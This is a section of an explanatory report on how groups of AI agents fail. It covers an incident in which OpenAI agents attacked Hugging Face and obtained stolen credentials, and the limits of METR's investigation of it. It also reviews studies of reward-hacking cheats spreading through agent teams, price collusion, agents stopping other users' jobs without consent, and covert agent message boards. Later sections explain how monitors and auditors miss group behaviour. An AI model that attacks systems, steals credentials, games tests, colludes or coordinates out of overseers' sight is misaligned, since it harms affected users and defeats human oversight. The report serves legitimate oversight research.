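Neither company's records alone were enough to link the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI. The companies found the link only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help it cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face knew which credentials the attacker had used, and OpenAI knew which ones its agents had obtained. The wiki's operators had nothing similar to compare.

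### The dispute over independence

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could study, and Nolan collected criticism of that arrangement. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Wildeford compared it to a plane crash inquiry where the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, argued that groups such as METR need to stay on good terms with the companies they examine because their access depends on it. Krueger wanted dozens of people without such ties to investigate, with as much time and access as they needed. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI to object to the limited scope.

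OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and many of the others appear only in paraphrase. It commented on emphasis and tone as well, and the investigators made changes in response. They kept one safeguard, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing with them on how to describe what was missing. They state that it had not, except where noted in the report. Readers have to trust them on this, but OpenAI could not remove something important without risking a public objection.

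METR took no payment apart from the computing credits. It says it valued the access because OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and made nine researchers available for detailed questions. METR calls this an excellent precedent. It also admits, with unusual frankness, to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this worry affected some decisions about wording and redactions, which largely concedes Krueger's point, though it stands by its conclusions.

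Wildeford's comparison is fair about the time but too harsh about the evidence, since most of the "wreckage" survived and the investigators measured how much. OpenAI also controlled access throughout. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of records, but OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing ones because collecting more would take too long. It changed its position only after its own check had confirmed how much was missing. The result was good, but the investigators had no power to require it.

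The limits on scope did more harm. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. The investigators could not follow this up because the agreement excluded the question of whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. The Nightingale collective revealed the network on DseWiki nine days after the investigators published their report. A broader inquiry would have had a reason to look for the network, though it might not have found it.

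### METR's call for root-cause investigations

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had set out how it thought incidents should be investigated. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. It had already documented 44 such incidents at several major companies. METR thinks an investigation should establish what the agents did, which parts of their training led them to do it, and whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause. It expects this to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries first so that the public can learn the basic facts sooner.

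The inquiry at OpenAI was one of these narrower ones, as a comparison with METR's own list of requirements shows.

| Access METR asked for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 per cent of the attackers |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | Transcripts covering a bit over 90 per cent of the main board's activity |
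| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers in some depth |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreement |
| Retraining a model without some of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears | Outside the agreement |

The last two items matter most for finding a cause. Without them, the investigators could not test OpenAI's explanation that the agents followed one another because they had been trained to collaborate. Only OpenAI can test it, unless it gives someone else access to its training data.

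## Why checks on each agent miss what the group does

Every agent in a system can meet its own standard while the system fails a standard set for the whole. Suppose that agents at three companies screen job applicants in turn. The first reads applications, the second marks a test and the third picks people to interview. At each stage, one group of applicants passes at 85 per cent of the rate of another group. Under the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 80 per cent suggests discrimination. Each agent passes this test, but the ratios multiply:

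0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85³ ≈ 0.61

If 50 per cent of the favoured group and 42.5 per cent of the other group pass each of the three stages, then 125 of every 1,000 applicants from the favoured group get an interview, compared with 77 of every 1,000 from the other group. The process as a whole clearly fails the test, and it would fail with only two stages (0.85² ≈ 0.72).

The calculation assumes that each company measures its ratio among the applicants who reach its own stage. If each company tested its agent on the full pool of applicants, the rejections could overlap. The second agent might reject only people whom the first had already rejected, and the final ratio could stay at 85 per cent. Three separate test reports would not show which had happened.

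### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether the agents are supposed to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, they have different goals and fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents that are supposed to compete, such as sellers in a market, cooperate instead. Conflict can arise even if every agent faithfully serves its principal, because the principals' interests differ. With the screening agents, the disadvantage accumulates from stage to stage without any of these three failures.

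Network effects can spread or worsen all of these failures. A small change in one agent, or in which agents are connected, can greatly change what the group does. Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake at once.

### A credit example from a bank

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, by researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, offers a proof that local checks do not guarantee a good collective result. Its example concerns "thin-file" applicants, who have short credit histories. Each agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a safety margin that grows with its uncertainty:

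score = estimate − (caution × uncertainty)

The local check tests whether the agent treats applicants with the same score in the same way, and the agent always passes. But thin-file applicants get lower scores than equally creditworthy people with long histories, so the agents approve fewer of them.

The proof is valid, but it shows less than the screening example. The gap would appear in any single agent's approvals, so a better check on each agent would find it. The screening agents, by contrast, pass even when someone checks their outcomes.

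The researchers also simulated 200 such agents, using simple formulas rather than language models. The gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points even though no agent violated the local check. However, the researchers had programmed the agents' caution to rise over time, so the result illustrates the mechanism but does not indicate how much the gap would be likely to grow in a real bank.

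The proposed remedy is a set of controls called ARIA. A bank would keep a register of its agents, map the models, data and tools they share, and monitor the whole group's outcomes. It could withdraw authority from agents when the group exceeded a limit. In the simulation, a control of this kind held the gap at 5.2 points, slightly above the limit of 5. The simulated control always had exact data on the gap, whereas a real bank would have delays and incomplete data about its applicants. The simulation also did not measure what the restrictions would cost.

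A second simulation tested an early-warning signal that compares the agents' mix of decisions with the mix the bank expects. It raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that only counted forbidden actions. But the researchers had designed the scenario so that the mix of harmless decisions shifted before any violation, which favours their signal. They acknowledge that the signal can miss harms that leave the monitored totals unchanged. For example, a bank that tracked only its overall approval rate would not notice if approvals moved from one group of applicants to another. They propose field trials with outside academics, because a bank testing its own controls has an interest in finding that they work.

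### A bias that no agent starts with

Experiments with language models show that a group can acquire a preference its members lacked. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. The agents remembered only their last five turns, and their instructions did not mention a group. Groups running on each of four models still settled on a single letter.

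Given a choice between Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 initially picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Yet their groups tended to settle on M, because agents reacted to failure differently depending on which letter they had tried first. An agent that had tried M without success, switched to Q and failed again went back to M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing an agent with an empty memory could not have revealed this difference.

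Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of the group needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The models were released in 2023 and 2024 and their choices had no consequences, so these figures are a poor guide to any current system.

Later work suggests that group size matters too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify the biases of individual agents, create new ones or override existing ones, and that the effect does not change steadily with group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500. As groups got larger, conformity stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to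 weaken. An auditor who has tested a group of 20 therefore cannot assume that a group of 500 will resist a bad majority any better.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer it requires. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or report the fault.

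When Vaid tested agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Anyone who had tested the model only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

Some of the cheating had a simpler cause, a sentence in the team instructions saying that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated, but only 4 out of 68 team agents did so without it.

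In one experiment, catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the methods stayed in the record, where other agents could find them. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat there, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. Warnings from honest agents helped mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied the cheat if it was unmarked, but 82 per cent copied it if it was already marked as accepted.

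Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, 30 per cent of the remaining agents were cheating three rounds after first exposure, compared with 12 per cent when the honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread from a single agent. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

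### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also do worse than a single agent without any member breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the researchers could see how each team traded safety against cost. They ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

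With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one team task is therefore weak evidence that the same model will do well on another.

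Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer finished its own part, but teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix a harm that a member had noticed. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, and because an AI model did the labelling. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7.

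A check on a single programmer would probably have found nothing wrong, because the programmer had done its assigned part. Rewarding agents for going beyond their assignments would also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Separate agents for separate users

In the sepsis task, all the agents had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people, as agents from different companies do. It compared teams in which each user had their own agent against a single coordinating agent that served everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings.

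In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The coordinator, running on Claude Opus 5, achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Teams achieved 30 per cent when their agents could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

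Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher group scores than other runs of the same scenario. An auditor who looked only at the group's result would therefore have favoured teams whose agents interfered with other users' jobs, so auditors need standards for individual agents as well as for the group.

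In group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99 per cent of team runs, but the request had reached its model before it placed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent. A log of sent messages would therefore make many of these agents appear to have ignored a request that their models had not yet received.

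Part of the coordinator's advantage came from having every user's request in one place. Companies that compete or hold confidential data may not want to share that much information with a coordinator, and more messages between separate agents may not make up for its absence. In a setting where patients' agents booked urgent clinic appointments, Opus 5 teams had a success rate of 81.0 per cent without direct messages and 69.5 per cent with them, though the teams without direct messages could still leave notes on shared patient records.

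### Prices that rise without an agreement

Pricing agents can produce what looks like collusion without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Fish and colleagues, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw the other's past prices but could not send messages, and prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers inserted a concern about price wars into one agent's notes and reran the market from that point, that agent's prices rose, which suggests that such reasoning helped to keep prices high.

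Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs when the instructions stressed protecting profits, and in 29 per cent when they mentioned undercutting. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another active seller had the strongest effect.

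High prices also depend on how many sellers there are and how alike they are. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*) found that two agents told to maximise long-term profit charged 22 per cent above the competitive price. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent aimed for short-term profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less market data. With three long-term sellers the markup was 36 per cent, and with five it was 3 per cent. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

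Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) report in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the way a company connects a model to the market can determine the prices that result. Agents that read the full price history and set one price per round kept prices high when they faced agents of the same type. Agents that received periodic summaries and gave a range of prices with a probability for each moved towards competitive prices. When the two types met, one could hold a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, though both stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine more than the model and its instructions.

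These markets were all simulated and had a handful of sellers, so the results do not show how often real customers overpay. But they show why an audit of the Singapore pricing agent in the booking example would need data on its competitors. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that a test of one bidder's history cannot detect coordination that exists only in the relation between bidders.

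### Would better checks on each agent be enough?

A defender of individual checks could argue, with good evidence, that many of these checks were just too narrow. The bank could have compared each agent's approval rates. Ashery and colleagues found the source of the bias towards M by giving single agents different memories. A test of one agent with a planted record would have revealed Vaid's cheating.

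Some agents also pass such a test. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. A team of agents that always did this would have no cheating to spread. In the clinic, giving every agent clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

However, testers have to guess which situations the other agents will create. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a developer's models may resist in one setting and not in another. Guessing is harder when the agents belong to different companies, because a partner can replace its agent without telling anyone.

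Some group results also do not depend on how any one agent responds to its prompt. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread themselves across two options. If all nine chose option A, the group managed six completions. In one version of the experiment, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts. In another, each saw a different number. Across all 24 groups, the two versions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together. Groups running on the model Sol averaged 5.12 completions with a shared number and 7.25 with different numbers. Gemini groups averaged 5.50 and 7.25, while Haiku groups chose A every time.

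Testing the agents one by one would have given the same results for both versions, apart from chance, because the prompts would have been the same. Only a test of the groups could show which version worked better. Individual checks can prevent failures that come from one agent's response to a situation testers foresee, but they cannot establish whether the agents' choices fit together.

### When local guarantees add up

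Local guarantees are enough if the group's standard is only that every agent meets its own standard. For example, if no agent in a company may pay more than €1,500 for a ticket and every agent keeps to that limit, the company does too.

For a total or a ratio, someone has to divide the allowance in advance. Three screening stages meet the four-fifths test if each has a ratio of at least

0.8^(1/3) ≈ 0.928

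or 92.8 per cent, measured among the applicants who reach that stage. With four stages, each would need 94.6 per cent. The companies therefore have to know how many stages there are, and an employer that adds one without telling the others breaks the guarantee.

If a behaviour can spread between agents, auditors need a guarantee about each agent that holds whatever the others do. If each agent cheats with probability at most *p*, no matter what it has seen, the expected share of cheaters is at most *p* in a network of any shape. Testing can give only limited support for such a guarantee, because zero cheats in 84 trials is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. In a network of 256 agents, that would mean up to nine cheaters on average.

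A standard that allows no failures at all is much harder to meet. If each of 256 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92

or 92 per cent. This matters when a single breach is enough to cause serious harm, for instance by exposing a password that all the others can use.

### Safety leads and written specifications

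If nobody in a team is responsible for the overall result, one remedy is to give an agent that job. Srinivasan and colleagues had the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. In a separate test, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. Compared with the ordinary team, across the models on the sepsis task, naming a lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, the specification raised it by 15, and the two together raised it by 32. The specification seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it did not lead them to test the complete program more often.

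Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the more capable models. The table shows the results for leads and shared instructions in both sets of experiments.

| Task | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis software (Srinivasan and colleagues) | A safety lead and a specification | Teams matched single agents on every model |
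| News recommender (Srinivasan and colleagues) | A safety lead and a specification | Within a few points of single agents, except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind |
| Consulting proposals (Srinivasan and colleagues) | An independent ethics lead | Opus 4.1 teams scored above a single agent |
| Computing budget (Paliskara and colleagues) | A lead told to rank jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
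| Merging code before a deadline (Paliskara and colleagues) | A lead, a published order of priority and a cut-off | 97 per cent of the best possible value, up from about 80; Opus 5 did about as well with the published order alone |
| Group orders (Paliskara and colleagues) | A lead with the sole right to place the order | No real improvement over simply running the task again |

A lead agent helped when no other agent on the team weighed the whole task. In the group orders, agents failed because they ordered before reading their messages, and a lead could make the same mistake. Software that blocked agents from ordering while they had unread messages worked better. With the block, 73 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without it.

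The evidence for safety leads in this form comes only from Claude models, and from teams where one organisation controlled every agent. A lead's power to rewrite any part of a program and ARIA's power to suspend agents both depend on that control. None of the four companies in the booking could appoint a lead with authority over the other three. But if they all worked through one travel platform, the platform could publish a common specification and refuse to forward a payment instruction until the sending agent had read its messages.

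## Measuring group behaviour when only part of the network is visible

To hold a group of agents to a group standard, an auditor needs records from the whole group, but usually has them from only some of its members. A simple model shows how much this hides. Treat the network as agents joined by exchanges, such as messages, payments or shared files, and suppose that each agent's records are available with probability *p*, independently of the others. For any one exchange, the auditor then sees

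both sides with probability *p*²
at least one side with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)²

| Share of agents with available records | Both sides visible | At least one side visible | Neither side visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 36% | 64% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 64% | 96% | 4% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% | 1% |

One agent's records are enough to show that an exchange took place, but the auditor needs both agents' records to check that the message received matches the one sent. The more agents a pattern involves, the less likely the auditor is to have all the records. If five agents fix a price together and records are available for 80 per cent of agents, the auditor will have all five sets only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵).

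Gaps like these make some questions unanswerable. *STL-GO* (2025), a formal language for writing rules about networks, lets a monitor with partial information return "undetermined" as well as yes or no. But its method assumes that every monitor has the full map of links between agents. Reid and colleagues point out that in an open environment no platform sits between the participants, so nobody can draw such a map. Even the number of agents can be uncertain, and without it nobody can calculate *p*. Moltbook had over 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could find only around 17,000 human principals behind them.

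### Gaps that are not random

Auditors usually receive records company by company. Suppose each company has a 60 per cent chance of handing over everything and otherwise hands over nothing. The auditor then sees both sides of an exchange 60 per cent of the time when it takes place inside one company, but only 36 per cent of the time when it takes place between two. If half of all exchanges cross a company boundary, such exchanges make up only 37.5 per cent of those the auditor can check from both sides, so the companies look more self-contained than they are.

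Software can cause the same bias. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists several blind spots at handovers, where monitoring of one agent ends before monitoring of the next begins.

Which agents are missing also matters. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how an attack spread among agents through the work they shared, and found that the three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. An auditor without those three agents' records would miss the source of 47 infections. On Moltbook, too, a few hubs have a large share of the contacts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) concludes that information there can persist however low its infectiousness. Strictly, that result holds only for infinitely large networks, but in a large real one the minimum infectiousness needed to persist can still be very low.

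*Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing the behaviour and links of unseen agents from the behaviour of visible ones. The method must first be trained on complete records of the agents that will later be hidden. A company could supply these records for its own agents, but probably not for a competitor's.

### When a growing problem looks as if it is dying out

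A behaviour that agents copy from one another grows if each carrier passes it on to more than one other agent on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, *R*. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply it to AI agents. In the simplest version of their model,

*R* = contacts × adoption

where "contacts" is the number of agents a carrier reaches before it corrects itself or someone stops it, and "adoption" is the probability that an agent it reaches takes up the behaviour. If a carrier reaches three agents and half of them adopt the behaviour, *R* is 1.5.

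Suppose an auditor can identify every carrier but has records of only 60 per cent of the transmissions. Dividing recorded transmissions by carriers gives 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the behaviour appears to be dying out. With 100 carriers at the start, the auditor would predict about 35 new carriers in the tenth round. The true value of 1.5 gives about 5,770, if the network is large enough.

The auditor can correct the figure by dividing it by the share of transmissions recorded, which gives 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. That share is hard to find because it depends on transmissions the auditor has not seen. If it were above 90 per cent, the corrected figure would be below 1 and the behaviour would be dying out.

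A second, independent list of handovers can help estimate how many the first one misses. Suppose the companies' logs contain 60 handovers, a travel platform's log contains 50, and 30 appear in both. The companies recorded 30 of the platform's 50, so they probably recorded about 60 per cent of all handovers, and the total is about 100. If both lists tend to miss the same handovers, this estimate of coverage is too high and the corrected *R* is too low.

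Epidemiologists use related methods to account for infections that nobody traced. *Sensitivity of contact-tracing for COVID-19 in Thailand* estimates that tracers found 67.6 per cent of transmission chains (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 81 per cent). If an auditor's coverage were that uncertain, a recorded value of 0.9 would mean a true *R* between 1.1 and 1.7, so the auditor would know that the behaviour was growing, but not how fast. *Measuring the unknown* uses the proportion of reported cases whose source is also on record to estimate the share of all cases that are reported. In simulated outbreaks the estimates had little bias, but their stated margins of error missed the true value too often. The method worked better with more than 100 investigated cases.

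A low count can result from containment as well as from missing records. In France in early 2020, tracers identified 0.3 to 0.9 further COVID-19 cases per case, while the reproduction number without countermeasures was around 2.5 to 3. *Early chains of transmission of COVID-19 in France, January to March 2020* attributes the difference partly to missed infections and partly to isolation, which prevented some infections. An auditor would face the same ambiguity if companies were already shutting down agents that carried the behaviour.

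Incomplete tracing can also hide the hubs. *Accuracy of Inferences About the Reproductive Number and Superspreading Potential of SARS-CoV-2* simulated an outbreak in which a few people caused most infections. When tracers followed only a quarter of contacts outside the household, the estimated reproductive number, *R*, fell from 4.00 to 1.49, and the estimates no longer showed that a few people caused most infections.

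An auditor can also ignore the links and count carriers over time. If there are 100, 150 and 225 carriers in successive rounds and the auditor always sees 60 per cent of them, the counts are 60, 90 and 135, which still grow by half each round. The measured growth rate will be wrong if coverage changes. For example, a steady 100 carriers would appear to grow by half if better logging raised coverage from 40 to 60 per cent.

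When counts are small or noisy, comparing each period only with the next also underestimates spread. *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* describes an estimator that compares counts at several intervals and works even when the coverage is unknown. It gave consistent results on German measles data after the researchers removed cases at random, but the cases missing from an audit are less likely to be random.

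For AI agents, researchers have measured parts of this process. Vaid could follow cheating from neighbour to neighbour because the experiment recorded every agent and link. Wu and colleagues measured adoption by giving agents an unfinished, harmful piece of work and telling them to continue. Across four set-ups, agents carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. At those rates in a real network, *R* would exceed 1 if each carrier reached more than about 1 to 2.5 others, depending on the rate. But Wu and colleagues warn against estimating *R* from their test, because contacts and containment differ between deployments and must be measured in each.

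### Four kinds of indicator

An auditor can estimate how far a behaviour has spread only if they know which behaviour to look for. Other indicators can point to a problem nobody has described yet, but each can also have a harmless cause.

| Indicator | Data needed | Harmless cause of the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in who contacts whom | Sender, receiver and time of each exchange, with reliable identities | A new supplier or a popular shared page |
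| Unusually similar actions | Comparable actions from many agents, or their answers to the same questions | The same underlying model or the same news |
| Prices, error rates and other outcomes | Results over time, with costs or a target to compare them with | A shortage or a rise in costs |
| Rising variance and autocorrelation | A long, regular series of measurements | Outside disturbances that have become larger or longer |

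In a mathematical model from *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), better routing or communication rules alone can push a population into a new collective state, so contact patterns deserve attention. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a monitor that maps agents' interactions and looks for anomalies in single agents, links between them and longer paths.

DseWiki offers a rare test of this kind of indicator, because the agents' own posts show that they were cooperating. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) counted how many pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours came from two different agents. Murtuza then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times to see what chance would produce. Different agents had made 88.55 per cent of the pairs, significantly less than chance. The main pattern was single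 agents making several edits in a row. An auditor with only this test would have missed the network, even though 31.6 per cent of all edits contained language that agents used to pass on information.

Murtuza's first attempt had the opposite fault. It found strong evidence of coordination, but only because the program had discarded all pairs by the same agent before running the test. Three other problems show how fragile such an analysis is:

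- A search for words such as "message" and "reply" found 33 relevant edits. After Murtuza read some posts and added the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay", it found 4,320.
- Eight general pages, including the front page, raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513.
- Two files wrote page names differently, so none of 5,217 deletions matched a page's history. After a correction, 3,969 did.

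The corrected test still treats each name as one agent, which may be wrong.

Similar actions are hard to interpret because most agents run on a few families of models and may agree without any contact. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market where agents follow early bets and suppress minority views. It suggests that the platform could delay showing the totals. An auditor could also use this delay as a test. If the agents' bets became less alike during the delay, copying probably explained part of the similarity.

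An auditor who measures outcomes may not need the agents' logs at all. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends tracking prices, bids, allocations and resource use for suspiciously stable patterns. In the booking example, an auditor could collect the fares that customers see, but it is difficult to know what those fares should have been. Researchers can calculate the competitive price in a simulated market, but in a real one they have to estimate it from costs and demand. Outcome measures also cannot show which agents caused the result.

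### Warnings before a sudden shift

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Suppose that *x* is the amount by which fares differ from their usual level, and that each day

new *x* = *a* × old *x* + random noise

Half of a disturbance remains after a day if *a* is 0.5, and nine tenths if *a* is 0.9. In this model *a* is also the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before. The variance of *x* is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − *a*², so raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it about four times as large. A rise in both autocorrelation and variance can be a sign that the system is losing its ability to return to normal.

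In theory, this should happen as *R* approaches 1 from below. *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence* reports that one detection method based on this idea worked for several diseases, but with many false alarms before a mumps outbreak in 2004. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* reports that the signal was hard to see before that wave. Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) write in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* that the general usefulness of such signals is still debated. A study of beehives, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), found no useful warning of colony collapse.

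These failures have known causes. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that variance and autocorrelation can both rise because outside noise has changed, even when no shift is approaching. The signal may also be absent if the auditor measures a quantity that has little to do with the part of the system losing stability. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), the signal may appear only very close to the shift in systems with many interacting parts.

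None of these studies involved AI agents, which may give even less warning. The message board behind the attack on Hugging Face drew dozens of agents within hours, which is too little time to collect a long series of measurements. A new version of a model can also change behaviour suddenly. Random gaps in the records add noise, which tends to lower the measured autocorrelation when it should be rising.

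### Nine real cases among 1,009 alerts

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that it watches 100,000 groups of agents, of which 10 are harmful. It detects 90 per cent of the harmful groups and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

10 × 0.9 = 9 real cases
99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only nine of the 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1 per cent, are real, and the monitor still misses one harmful group. At half an hour per alert, reviewers would need about 500 hours to check them all. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless groups.

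A second monitor can reduce the number of false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about eight real cases and ten false alarms remain. The improvement would be smaller if both monitors read the same incomplete logs, because they would be likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### How well detectors work

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on records of agents solving puzzles in simulated escape rooms. Every step had a known correct answer, so software could label the errors.

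| Detector | Examples it learned from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma language models acting as judges | None | 0.54–0.60 |
| DOMINANT, which analyses links between steps | Normal steps only | 0.70 |
| DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | A small share of labelled errors | 0.80 |
| XGBoost, a general statistical method | Fully labelled data | 0.88 |

The best results therefore depended on having many labelled errors, which are expensive to collect for real systems. The language-model judges also cost about a hundred times as much to run as the conventional detectors. AI reviewers can also introduce errors of their own, as METR's analysts did. Detectors were slightly worse at finding the first error in a chain, the one an auditor most needs to find, than at finding the same kind of error on its own.

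The test is a poor guide to rare group harm for two reasons. About 20 per cent of the steps were errors, compared with one harmful group in 10,000 in the example above. The detectors also checked for wrong steps, but a group can cause harm even when every step is correct.

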